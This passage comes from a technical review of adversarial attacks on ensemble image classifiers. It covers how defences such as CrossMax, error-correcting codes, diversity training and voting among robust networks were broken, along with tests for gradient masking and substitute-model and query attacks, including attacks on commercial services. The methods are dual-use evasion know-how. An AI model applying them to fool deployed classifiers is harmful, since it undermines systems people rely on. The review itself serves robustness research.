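| Member 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 4.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Combined | 1.0 (sum) | 4.0 (sum) | 0 (median) | −0.4 (median) |

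Each class already has a 0 here, so step 2 changes nothing, and "stop" wins. With two classes and an odd number of members, the median version always gives the same result as a majority vote, apart from exact ties, because each member's top class gets a 0 and the class that most members rank first therefore has a median of 0.

Unlike a vote, CrossMax has a gradient, since maxima and medians change continuously. But that gradient carries very little information about the ensemble. In the table, small changes to the picture leave the score for "stop" at 0, while the score for "speed limit" depends only on Member 1. As the picture changes further, the scores depend on different members, and the gradient changes abruptly.

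Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the two subtractions by attacking ten ordinary networks together with a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 4% without the subtractions and 22% with both. Either subtraction alone gave 4% or less, and doing them in the reverse order gave 0%. After a similar comparison on their full defence, they concluded that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients by accident.

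Besides CrossMax, the full defence stacks four copies of each image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and adds random noise, shifts, and changes of contrast and colour. It also attaches a small classifier to each of many layers of one network and uses those classifiers as the ensemble's members, on the reasoning that an image altered to fool the last layer still resembles its original class in the earlier ones. The strongest version without adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

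Those figures came from AutoAttack, a standard suite of three gradient attacks and one query-based attack, Square Attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used all four during development, but their reported results come from AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which consists of two gradient attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained the defence themselves using the released code and repeated "the AutoAttack evaluation considered by the authors", so their baseline evaluation almost certainly included no query-based attack either. Gradient attacks alone are a poor test of a defence that may be masking its gradients.

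### How the CrossMax defence failed

Zhang and colleagues ran stronger attacks on 100 test images, with a budget of 8/255. The first three additions below are cumulative:

| Attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + images built on a model with a mean in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
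| + averaging over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging, adjusted steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Of the three additions to PGD, replacing CrossMax with a mean lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 the most. Zhang and colleagues fed the images they had built on the mean version to the original defence, which misclassified many of them too. The gradient attacks on CrossMax had therefore missed adversarial examples that were within the budget. This ruled out the possibility that the mean version was easier to attack because CrossMax provided real robustness.

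The attack dealt with the noise using expectation over transformation (EoT), which computes the gradient several times with fresh random draws and averages the results. Adding more draws helped up to about 100.

An earlier version of their evaluation had a serious bug. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so after k stages the change could be k times the permitted size. Some perturbations were ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, who co-designed the defence, found the error. The figures above come from the corrected version, which saves the altered images and checks them with a separate program.

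The attack relied on white-box access, because replacing CrossMax with a mean requires the members' logits. It shows that most images have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, but not how many queries a query attacker would need to find one.

### Tests that expose masking

Plotting the loss is the simplest check. Zhang and colleagues plotted it over a flat slice of input space that included the direction of a known adversarial example, and found a surface covered in spikes. Fixing the random draws or averaging over many of them made the surface much smoother, so most of the spikes came from the defence's noise. Another warning sign is an attack that fails even with no limit on the size of the change, since it could replace the image altogether.

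Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a stricter test that plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Choose a test image, then draw many random points well inside the budget and one at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the edge point one label and all the other points another.
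4. Run the original attack on this new classifier. Because the edge point is an adversarial example, a good attack should succeed.
5. Try the same number of random guesses. If they succeed about as often, the test is too easy.

To pass the test, an evaluation's attack had to find a planted weakness at least 95% of the time. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed. In one, the attack found the weakness only 4% of the time. That defence's designers had reported a robust accuracy of 60.15%, but a corrected attack reduced it to 1% or less. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on the original evaluation of the CrossMax defence, which scored 60%.

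Passing the test proves less than failing it, because two faulty evaluations passed. One passed because the attack worked, but the researchers had given it the wrong labels to attack. The test also needs adjusting for some ensembles. For example, Zimmermann and colleagues retrained all the final layers of a defence that had several.

Researchers can also run a query attack alongside a gradient attack. If the query attack finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient was misleading. If the query attack does no better, the result is harder to interpret. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 24.3% for Square Attack and 18.7% for HopSkipJump, no better than its gradient attacks, and concludes that the robustness is genuine. But it limited the two attacks to 5,000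 and 3,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues stress that label-only attacks can match gradient attacks if they run until they stop improving, so a low query limit could hide a misleading gradient.

### When smoothing becomes expensive

Averaging over noise gives an attacker a direction on any bounded score, however jagged, but the number of queries depends on how jagged it is. Suppose the score consists of a steady trend with slope a, plus a jagged part of typical size s that varies independently from one noisy point to the next. With noise of width σ, the attacker needs about

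1 + s² / (2σ²‖a‖²)

times as many noise vectors as on a smooth surface to get an equally good estimate. The product σ‖a‖ is the typical change that the trend produces across the noise. If the jagged part is the same size, the attacker needs 1.5 times as many vectors, but if it is ten times larger, the attacker needs 51 times as many.

Wider noise helps because it increases the trend's contribution without changing the size of the jagged part. In the last case, doubling σ would cut the factor from 51 to 13.5. But if the noise is much wider than the budget, the attacker is measuring a region it isn't allowed to use.

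The k-WTA attack evaluated the network two million times per image, with 20,000 perturbations at each of 100 steps. At Clarifai's 2018 price, that many queries would cost about $4,800 per image. Tramèr and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of evaluations that would work, and the SecML-Torch example suggests that far fewer might be enough. Still, a researcher can run two million evaluations locally much more easily than an outsider can send two million queries to a service.

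Jaggedness can also hurt the defender. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that k-WTA's jumps created wrong answers on inputs that an ordinary network would confidently get right, and an attacker can find those inputs by random search.

Mahmood and colleagues point out that some forms of masking can block score-based attacks too. If a system rounds its scores so coarsely that they hardly ever change, the attacker learns almost nothing from the differences between them until the label flips. The attacker can then switch to a label-only method such as the one that worked on the boosted trees.

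## What happened when ensemble defences were tested?

Ensembles of ordinary networks have mostly failed against white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the networks. Ensembles whose members were each trained on adversarial examples did better, and were slightly more robust than their best member. Researchers know much less about how either kind performs against query-based attacks, because most of the tests were white-box.

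That imbalance goes back at least to 2017, when Warren He and colleagues published *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong*. According to Mahmood and colleagues, the paper showed that combining several weak defences did not produce a strong one against a white-box attacker, and it did not consider a black-box attacker.

The table lists the main tests since then, with the white-box ones first. All used CIFAR-10 except the one on REGroup, which used ImageNet.

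| Defence | Claimed accuracy | Attack | What the attacker had | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes (each member answers a different yes-or-no question) | 57.4% at ε = 0.031 | PGD on the members' raw outputs | full access | under 5% |
| Diversity training (members learn to favour different wrong classes) | 48.4% at ε = 0.01 | longer PGD, then a walk along the boundary | full access | 0% |
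| EMPIR (members with coarsely rounded weights vote) | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | PGD on averaged probabilities | full access | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |
| Majority vote of three robust networks | designers' own test | AutoAttack on one member at a time | full access | 57.32% at ε ≈ 0.03 |
| Majority vote of three robust networks | designers' own test | RayS | labels from queries | 62.57% at ε ≈ 0.03 |
| Error-correcting codes | none for this attack | transfer from an imitation of the defence | labels from queries, training images | 22.9% |
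| Diversity training | none for this attack | transfer from an imitation of the defence | labels from queries, training images | 14.7% |
| REGroup (a network's layers rank the classes) | designers' own test | Boundary Attack, apparently on the network without the vote | labels from that network | 50% |

### Error-correcting codes

Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami's 2019 defence gives every class a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s, and trains each ensemble member to predict one bit of it. For example, one member might predict whether an image shows any of a cat, a ship, a frog or a truck. The ensemble returns the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted string.

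Suppose the codewords are 00000 for "cat", 11100 for "dog" and 00111 for "ship". If the first member gets a picture of a cat wrong, the prediction is 10000, which is still closest to "cat". To change the answer to "dog", an attacker has to fool two of the first three members. The last two don't affect the choice between "cat" and "dog", because both codewords have the same bits there. When the outputs are plain bits, the choice between any two classes is a majority vote among the members whose bits differ. If every pair of codewords differs in at least θ places, the ensemble can tolerate (θ − 1)/2 wrong members, rounded down.

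This defence looked strong, with a reported accuracy of 57.4%, but Tramèr and colleagues noticed that its reported accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then get more than 10% right on ten equally common classes. The original attack must have missed adversarial examples.

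They traced the problem to the last few operations. Each member's raw output went through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The code then took a logarithm and applied softmax, and the attack's loss function took another logarithm. Chains like this lose numerical precision. The sigmoid of 20, for instance, is 0.999999998, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. The computed slope is then exactly zero, even though the raw output still changes with the picture.

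Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the logarithm, then attacked the remaining model with a loss that compares class scores directly. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels from five random starting points, counting an attack as successful if it succeeded at any step. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

The idea may be better than that result suggests. In Verma and Swami's version, groups of four members shared most of their layers, so a change that fooled one member could easily fool the others in its group. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, varied the amount of sharing in ensembles of 16 members. Under their strongest white-box attack at ε = 0.031, accuracy was 1.4% when four members shared layers, 7.1% when two did, and 26.4% when every member was a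 separate network. Ordinary ensembles of 6 and 16 networks, which averaged their probabilities, had almost no accuracy left.

The number of wrong bits supports the same explanation. Any two of these codewords differed in at least eight places, so four wrong bits could be enough to change the answer. Attacks most often flipped eight bits when the layers were heavily shared, while the count varied much more with separate networks and had only a small peak near four. Longer codes did not help, as 32 members kept 25.0% and 64 kept 23.6%. Philippon and Gagné suspect that the yes-or-no questions become too similar when there are more members.

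The 26.4% could still be too high. All of their attacks were untargeted, and targeting each wrong label in turn helped lower Tramèr's result from just under 20% to under 5%. They also ran no query attack. To check for gradient masking, they showed that accuracy fell to about zero once ε reached 0.08, a test the original defence would have failed.

Adversarial training raised the figure further. The ensemble kept 41.6% when each member trained on examples built to fool that member, but only 34.2% when all members trained on examples built to fool the whole ensemble. An attack on the whole ensemble needs to fool only some of the members, so the others learn little from its examples.

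### Diversity training

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) proposes a training objective meant to make the members differ. Every member still learns to give the correct class the highest probability, but the objective encourages members to spread the remaining probability differently over the wrong classes. It treats each member's wrong-class probabilities as a vector, scales the vectors to length 1, and rewards the ensemble for the volume they span, which is largest when the vectors are at right angles. For a picture of a cat, one member might then have "dog" as its second choice and another "frog", so the same small change to the picture should be less likely to push both towards the same wrong answer.

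The reported gains were moderate. With five members and ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 44.2%, compared with 37.4% for an ordinary ensemble. The strongest version that Tramèr and colleagues tested had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at the same budget.

Two details made them doubt those figures. At ε = 0.02, the defence appeared to beat a leading adversarially trained network by 30.4% to 27.8%, which they thought unlikely. PGD also tended to do worse than BIM, an almost identical attack that starts from the original image instead of a random point nearby. Both attacks had taken only ten steps of size ε/10, which can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget only if they all go the same way. From a random start, a pixel may have up to twice as far to go, which could explain why PGD did worse.

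Defeating the defence took little more than running the attack for longer. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy was 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Repeating the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%.

For the remaining images, Tramèr and colleagues switched to the Brendel & Bethge attack, a white-box relative of the Boundary Attack that uses gradients to follow the decision boundary. It left 5% correctly classified, and repeating it a few times reduced that to 0%.

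Later researchers combined the diversity objective with other defences. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) adds adversarial training designed for ensembles and reports better accuracy under AutoAttack in most of the cases tested.

### EMPIR

EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store numbers with different precision. On CIFAR-10, one network uses full precision. The second limits its weights to 4 bits, or 16 possible values, and its activations (the numbers passed between layers) to 2 bits. The third uses 2 bits for both. The hope was that networks with different precision would make different mistakes.

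Rounding can destroy gradients, but EMPIR's designers had already replaced the missing gradients with approximations in their own tests. Tramèr and colleagues therefore tried the simplest attack they could think of, running 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three members' probabilities.

This is not quite the right target, because an attacker needs only two wrong votes and any effort spent on the third member is wasted. The plan was to improve the attack if it failed, but it reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% at ε = 0.1, a budget about three times as large, so its 40-step attack must have missed many adversarial examples.

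### A vote among robust networks

The defences above are meant to get robustness from differences between the members or from how the system combines them. Devvrit and colleagues started with members that were already robust because they had been adversarially trained, either with the standard method, which trains on PGD examples, or with the later variants TRADES and MART. Under AutoAttack, single networks kept 46.94% accuracy with the standard method, 54.08% with TRADES and 54.86% with MART.

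The tests used several attacks on a three-member voting ensemble. One sums the members' logits and ignores the vote. Another attacks each pair of members in turn. At each step, the "weakest voter" attacks target the least confident member that still votes correctly.

| Attack | Access | Three TRADES | Two TRADES, one standard | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on summed logits | full | 58.85% | 64.95% | 65.22% |
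| Carlini–Wagner loss on each pair | full | 58.28% | 58.83% | 60.59% |
| Brendel & Bethge on the weakest voter | full | 56.9% | 57.56% | 58.68% |
| FAB (another gradient attack) on the weakest voter | full | 56.62% | 57.54% | 59.03% |
| AutoAttack on the weakest voter | full | 54.9% | 56.03% | 57.32% |
| RayS | labels only | 62.6% | 61.6% | 62.57% |

With voting, the mixed ensemble kept 57.32% accuracy under the strongest attack, about 2.5 points more than its best member. Summing the logits instead had left the ensemble below that member. The attacker knew everything about the ensemble, so the advantage of voting did not depend on secrecy.

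The benefit of voting depended on the members being different. A vote among three TRADES networks kept 54.9% accuracy, less than a point above a single one, while summing their logits kept 56.4%. Replacing one TRADES network with the standard one raised the vote's accuracy to 56.03%. The standard network was about seven points less accurate on its own, but a weaker member can help a vote more than a stronger one if it fails on different images from the others.

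How the attacker handled the vote also made a large difference. If Devvrit and colleagues had run only the attack on summed logits, they would have reported 65.22% for the mixed ensemble, nearly eight points too high. That attack can raise the total for a wrong class by pushing harder and harder on one weak member, but that member still has only one vote.

They then looked for the best three-member ensemble from seven networks. Attacking all 35 possible ensembles is slow, so they built adversarial examples against each network separately. They scored each ensemble by how many of these examples at least two of its members still classified correctly. The scores agreed moderately well with the results of attacking the ensembles directly (a rank correlation of about 0.5), and the best ensemble was always among the three with the highest scores.

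That ensemble kept 59.84% accuracy under attack. Its strongest member, a network trained with TRADES-AWP, kept 57.6% by itself, so voting added about 2.2 percentage points. Without TRADES-AWP in the pool, voting added about 4.3 points, from 54.86% for the best single network to 59.2% for the best vote.

These improvements are real but small for three times the computation. Single networks trained on extra unlabelled images had already passed 59% when the paper came out. The figures may also slightly overstate the vote's robustness. Devvrit and colleagues report accuracy under the most successful single attack, whereas an attacker could run all of them and keep whichever worked on each image. Also, 59.84% is the best of 35 results, so some of its lead could be luck.

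### RayS against the vote

Devvrit and colleagues ran the label-only RayS attack on the vote to check for gradient masking and found no sign of it. RayS left 62.57% of images correctly classified on the ensemble with one member of each kind, while the best white-box attack left 57.32%.

The test used about 2,500 images, giving a margin of error of about two points either way, so the five-point gap is real, at least for RayS as run here. Hiding everything except the label let about five more images in every hundred survive. A stronger query attack or a longer run would reduce that number, and hiding the ensemble's members can't help with images that already survive an attacker who knows everything.

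RayS trailed the best white-box attack by only 3.4 points on the single adversarially trained network that Chen and Gu tested. The gap was wider for the vote, which might mean that votes are a little harder to attack using only predicted labels, but the networks differed and one comparison is weak evidence.

Under RayS, the three ensembles in the table scored almost the same, from 61.6% to 62.6%. Mixing training methods gave a benefit of about 2.4 points under the best white-box attack but no visible benefit under RayS, though the sample is too small to rule one out. Devvrit and colleagues also give no RayS results for the individual members, so their tests do not show how much voting helps against an attacker who only sends queries.

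The researchers briefly tried Square Attack, a score-based query attack in AutoAttack. On a sample of 1,000 images, Square Attack and FAB together found only one adversarial example that the suite's other attacks had missed, so the researchers dropped both to save time.

### REGroup

*REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) seems to offer better evidence on query attacks, because it tests its defence against two of them. It builds an ensemble from one existing ImageNet network. Each of the network's top five layers supplies two voters, one that uses the layer's positive responses and one that uses the negative. Every voter ranks all 1,000 classes by how closely the layer's responses to the picture match its responses to training images from each class.

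The system combines the ten rankings with a Borda count, which gives a class one point for every class ranked below it. Tiwari and colleagues chose this rule partly because it has a reputation for withstanding manipulation. With so many classes, though, one voter can have a lot of influence. Suppose nine voters put "cat" first and "dog" second, so "cat" leads by nine points. If the tenth voter ranks "cat" ten or more places below "dog", "dog" overtakes it. A majority vote would have returned "cat" by nine votes to one. The Borda count limits an extreme voter more than summed logits do, but one voter can still put a class up to 999 points ahead of another.

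Built on ResNet-50, REGroup correctly classified 50% of images altered by the Boundary Attack and 71% of those altered by SPSA, which uses the model's scores. It correctly classified 88% of the unaltered images that ResNet-50 got right. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that REGroup does not mask gradients.

The REGroup evaluation measured accuracy only on images for which the attack had succeeded, and the network's ordinary softmax output was wrong on every one of those. The attacks therefore seem to have queried the ordinary network and not the Borda count. If so, these were transfer tests. The Boundary Attack stops just past the boundary of whatever model it queries, so even a slight difference between REGroup and the original network could restore the right label. An attacker who queried REGroup would follow REGroup's own boundary. Half of the Boundary Attack's images fooled REGroup even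 though they were apparently made without querying it.

### Imitating the ensemble

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues asked whether defences that had failed with full access might still work against an outsider. Their nine defences included error-correcting codes and diversity training. They used queries, but not to search for adversarial examples directly:

1. Take some or all of the images on which the defence trained, and query the defence for its label on each.
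2. Train a small network to reproduce those labels.
3. Shift every image slightly in a direction that this network responds to, and add the shifted copies to the collection.
4. Query the new images, train again, and continue for four rounds.
5. Attack the imitation with gradients, and try the results on the defence.

If the attacker starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the collection doubles each round and reaches 400,000 labelled images by the fourth. This takes many queries, but the attacker makes them only once and can then attack any number of images. An attacker who starts with 1% of the training images needs only 4,000 labels.

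The figures below are for MIM, a gradient attack with momentum that worked best against an undefended network. In the "no queries" column, the attacker had all the training images with their original labels but never queried the defence.

| | No queries | Queries, 1% of data | Queries, 25% of data | Queries, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 38.4% | 79.3% | 59.7% | 25.9% |
| Error-correcting codes | 38.1% | 93.3% | 41.4% | 22.9% |
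| Diversity training | 38.5% | 73.1% | 41.2% | 14.7% |
| Buffer zones, 8 members | 89.2% | 99.3% | 97.1% | 92.6% |

With a quarter of the data or more, both ensembles that had failed white-box tests did worse than no defence. Mahmood and colleagues had no good explanation for why diversity training lowered accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, diversity training made almost no difference and error-correcting codes helped by about seven points on average.

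Buffer zones did far better. In this defence, eight networks each apply their own secret transformation to the picture, and the system rejects any input on which they disagree. The score is high partly because the test counts rejections as successes for the defence. Rejecting inputs also hurts ordinary users, since accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell by 17 points.

The imitation attack is also poorly suited to this defence. Mahmood and colleagues discarded every image that the system rejected, because their imitation had no "rejected" class. This removed much of the attacker's training data, which may be why the attack on buffer zones was slightly less effective with queries than without. A direct label-only attack could use the rejections. It would start from an image that all eight networks already misclassify and move towards the original, treating each rejection as a failed step.

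Mahmood and colleagues left out direct query attacks because, they argued, even a little randomness in a defence makes such attacks perform poorly. The concern is fair for some of the nine defences, but the ensembles built with diversity training and error-correcting codes are not randomised. For these two, the study measures how well attacks using an imitation of the target work, but it doesn't test boundary or score-based searches.

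### Evaluations from 2024 onwards

Of the CIFAR-10 ensembles described so far, Devvrit's vote, from 2020, still has the highest robust accuracy at a perturbation size of around 8/255. CrossMax appeared to overtake it in 2024, but CrossMax's accuracy collapsed under stronger white-box attacks.

Newer black-box studies focus more on how an ensemble's members are trained than on how many there are. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on leading ImageNet defences with a perturbation budget of 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded on 87.39% of images against an undefended network and on 2.17% against an adversarially trained network from 2020. They also found that defences tuned to withstand AutoAttack generally withstood black-box attacks, so white-box robustness is a reasonable guide to black-box robustness.

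Attackers can also use robust networks. The BASES attack builds adversarial examples on several surrogate models and uses queries to decide how much weight to give each one. Against the most robust targets, it succeeded on 1.26% of images with ordinary surrogates and on 12.55%, about ten times as many, when the surrogates included a robust network from a published defence.

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, tested query and transfer attacks on single networks, ensembles, and models spread over several machines. They changed ordinary training settings, especially the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. A higher rate improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%, while a lower rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%. Both patterns held for ensembles.

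Their explanation is smoothness. A high learning rate tends to produce a network whose loss curves gently as the input changes. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original image, c the amount by which the loss has to rise before the label changes, and σ the largest curvature. Any successful change δ then has a length of at least

‖δ‖ ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

If c is 1 and ‖g‖ is 10, a loss with no curvature guarantees that any adversarial example is at least 0.1 away. With a curvature σ of 10, the guaranteed distance drops to 0.08. More curvature allows a closer adversarial example, which a query attack can find using the target's outputs.

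A transfer attack can't adapt in that way. It builds its example on a surrogate model, whose loss is usually smooth, and the example is more likely to fail on a target whose loss is bumpy. A low learning rate therefore protects a network against transfer attacks but makes it easier to attack directly.

An ensemble could do well in an imitation test like Mahmood's, or in REGroup's tests, because its loss is bumpy, but the same bumpiness would leave it more exposed to RayS or Square Attack. Zimmer and Karame searched for settings that balance resistance to the two kinds of attack, and found some that resisted both better than adversarial training or JPEG compression did. The models spread over several machines gained the most, ahead of the ensembles.

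## Can an attacker discover the hidden members and the voting rule?

An attacker can often build a working copy of an ensemble from its outputs, and can sometimes infer how many members it has. But the attacker usually can't recover the members themselves by querying alone, because different sets of members can produce the same output for every input.

Few attacks need all of this information. A transfer attack needs a copy of the combined function F, though a rough copy may be enough. Facts about the ensemble's construction, such as the members' architecture, can help an attacker choose surrogates. Only white-box attacks, such as the one on the weakest voter, need access to the members themselves. Score-based and decision-based attacks need none of this, because they use only F's outputs at the points they query.

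### Learning enough to evade a classifier

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, distinguished learning a classifier from learning enough to evade it. Their attacker is a spammer who has one message that a filter blocks and one that it lets through, and who can query the filter about any other message. Each change to the ideal sales pitch has a cost. The spammer tries to get a message through at the lowest cost, or within a fixed factor of it, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

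Lowd and Meek studied linear filters, which add up a weight for every word in a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. This is a weighted vote with words as the voters, and parts of it can be very hard to learn. Suppose three words have weights of 3, 5 and 9, and a fourth has a weight of 0.5. With a threshold of 8, the fourth word matters, because a message with the first two words totals exactly 8 and the fourth pushes it over. With a threshold of 10, no combination of the other words comes close enough for the fourth to matter. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a word ever matters is NP-complete, because it requires finding out whether some of the weights add up to a given total. The same argument applies to a weighted vote among models if every combination of votes can occur, so even someone who knows all the weights may have no quick way to tell whether a member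 with a small weight ever changes the result.

Evading the filter is much easier. If every change costs the same, the spammer can start from the message that gets through and work back towards the ideal one:

1. Undo one difference at a time, keeping each change that still gets through.
2. Try replacing any two remaining differences with a single new one.
3. Repeat until neither step helps.

This procedure provably ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes, after polynomially many queries. Lowd and Meek tested a faster version on two filters trained on Hotmail messages, using a list of 23,000 English words. More than half of the completed runs came within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. The median run took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With a list of 1,000 common words, the medians fell to 25,000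 and 10,000. These figures exclude the 16% and 28% of runs that never found a word to change the filter's answer.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to classifiers that split the input space into two regions, one of them convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). Some ensembles do this. For example, if a system passes an input only when all of its linear detectors pass it, the region that passes is convex. When the size of a change is measured as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, an attacker needs only polynomially many queries to find an input that passes with close to the smallest possible change. Mapping the boundary of a convex region can take exponentially many. The attacker can therefore evade the whole set of detectors without learning what any of them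 does. The guarantee doesn't extend to majority votes in general, because a vote among three linear members can produce two regions that are both non-convex.

### Training a substitute

The imitation attack that Mahmood and colleagues ran on ensembles follows a method from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Mahmood's group began with images on which the defence had trained, but Papernot and colleagues needed only a few inputs of the right kind. For handwritten digits, they used either 150 standard test images or 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. In each round, the attacker trains the substitute model on the target's labels and then makes a new input from each existing one:

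x_new = x + λ · sign(∇G_y(x))

where y is the label that the target returned and G_y is the substitute's score for it. With λ at 0.1, each pixel moves by up to a tenth of its range. The new inputs lie in directions where the substitute's answer changes quickly, so their labels help to locate the target's boundary. Random noise did not work as a source of new inputs. After six rounds, 100 digits have become 6,400.

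The first target was a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned labels but kept the design hidden. The substitute was only 81% accurate on ordinary digits, compared with about 95% for the target, but 84% of the adversarial examples built on it fooled the target. A substitute trained starting from the trackpad digits was only 67% accurate, but 79% of its adversarial examples fooled the target.

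Services run by Amazon and Google were also vulnerable. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to train a substitute for each service's model, then altered 10,000 images of digits. The altered images fooled Amazon's model 96% of the time and Google's 89% of the time. Amazon's documentation identified its model as a logistic regression, but the researchers never found out what Google was using. It could have been an ensemble, which would not have changed how the attack ran.

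These conditions were easy for the attacker because the perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 and digits are much simpler than photographs. Some targets were also harder to copy than others. In a separate test, a neural substitute agreed with a decision tree on only 61% of digits, compared with 84% to 89% for four other kinds of model. Papernot and colleagues say the substitute's design had little effect, although success rates in one of their comparisons ranged from 43% to 76%.

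A substitute is much less useful when the attacker needs a specific wrong label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this with five ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. When they altered images to make one network give any wrong label, the other networks' accuracy on those images fell to between 5% and 39%. When they aimed for a chosen label, the other networks returned it at most 4% of the time. The networks' boundaries around the correct class were similar, but further from the original image they gave different wrong labels.

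Building targeted examples on four networks at once raised the share that the fifth labeled as intended to between 11% and 46%. Clarifai's service gave 18% of such examples a label close to the intended one, compared with 2% of those built on a single network. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that targeted examples from a single ImageNet model transferred at most 0.2% of the time, while gradient-based attacks almost always succeeded. Ilyas and colleagues contrast the 18% on Clarifai with their own direct query attacks, which succeeded on more than 90% of images, though against a different target. An attacker who needs a specific label is therefore better off querying the ensemble directly than trying to copy it.

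### Predicting the design from the answers

Some features of a network's design leave traces in its outputs. Oh et al. (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, trained a "metamodel" to recognise these traces. They trained 10,000 digit classifiers with different layers, training methods and data, and kept the 8,582 that were at least 98% accurate. They then made ensembles by grouping networks that differed only in their random seed. They trained the metamodel on the outputs of 5,000 classifiers for 100 images, and tested how well it predicted 12 attributes of 1,000 other classifiers, including whether each was an ensemble.

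| What the metamodel saw | Average over all attributes | Uses max pooling? | Is an ensemble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 34.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Top label | 39.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| All labels, ranked | 69.7% | 90.8% | 62.4% |
| All probabilities | 73.4% | 94.9% | 54.0% |
| All scores, for specially designed images | 80.1% | 99.5% | 60.2% |

The metamodel almost always correctly predicted whether a network used max pooling, a common way of shrinking an image between layers, but it was little better than chance at detecting an ensemble. This does not prove that ensembles are hard to detect, because the metamodel did worse with probabilities than with rankings. Probabilities contain the ranking, so a better metamodel should have done at least as well with them. Oh and colleagues also tested only ensembles of identically designed networks, which may be the hardest to recognise.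 They did not try to predict the number of members or the aggregation rule.

Knowing the target's design helped the attacks only slightly. With 100 queries, the metamodel identified which of five families an ImageNet network belonged to 90.4% of the time. Adversarial examples built on networks from the predicted family caused errors on 85.7% of images, compared with 82.2% for examples built on a mixture of families. An ensemble that mixes families has no single family to identify, so the benefit might be smaller still.

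Later work has focused on making the prediction apply more widely. *DREAM* (2024) trains a metamodel intended to work on targets from a different domain than the attacker's own models, but it still assumes that the target returns probabilities.

### What vote shares reveal about the rule

Published vote shares can reveal the number of members without any metamodel. If n members have equal votes, every share is a multiple of 1/n. An attacker who sees a share of 1/2 on one input and 2/3 on another knows that n is a multiple of 6. It might not be 6, since twelve members that always vote in identical pairs would produce the same shares as six. Rounding shares to two decimal places hides the 1/n steps between them once there are more than about a hundred members.

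The calculation gives the wrong number of members if their votes are unequal. Three members with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can produce shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which look like the votes of ten equal members. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, can also mislead an attacker. The original method counts one vote per tree, but the widely used scikit-learn software averages the trees' probabilities, as McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*. If three trees assign a class the probabilities 3/7, 1/2 and 1, the average is 9/14, which looks like nine votes out of fourteen.

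Labels reveal less about the rule. Suppose three members choose between two classes with weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Any two of them outweigh the third, so the ensemble always gives the same label as a plain majority vote. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the first member decides every case, and an attacker who sees only labels could not distinguish the ensemble from that member alone.

### Different members, identical answers

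Even complete knowledge of the vote shares doesn't determine the members. Suppose an ensemble of three sees a stop sign under three conditions. The table lists which members vote "stop" in two possible ensembles:

| Picture | First ensemble | Second ensemble | Published answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Members 1 and 2 | Members 1 and 2 | stop, 2 of 3 |
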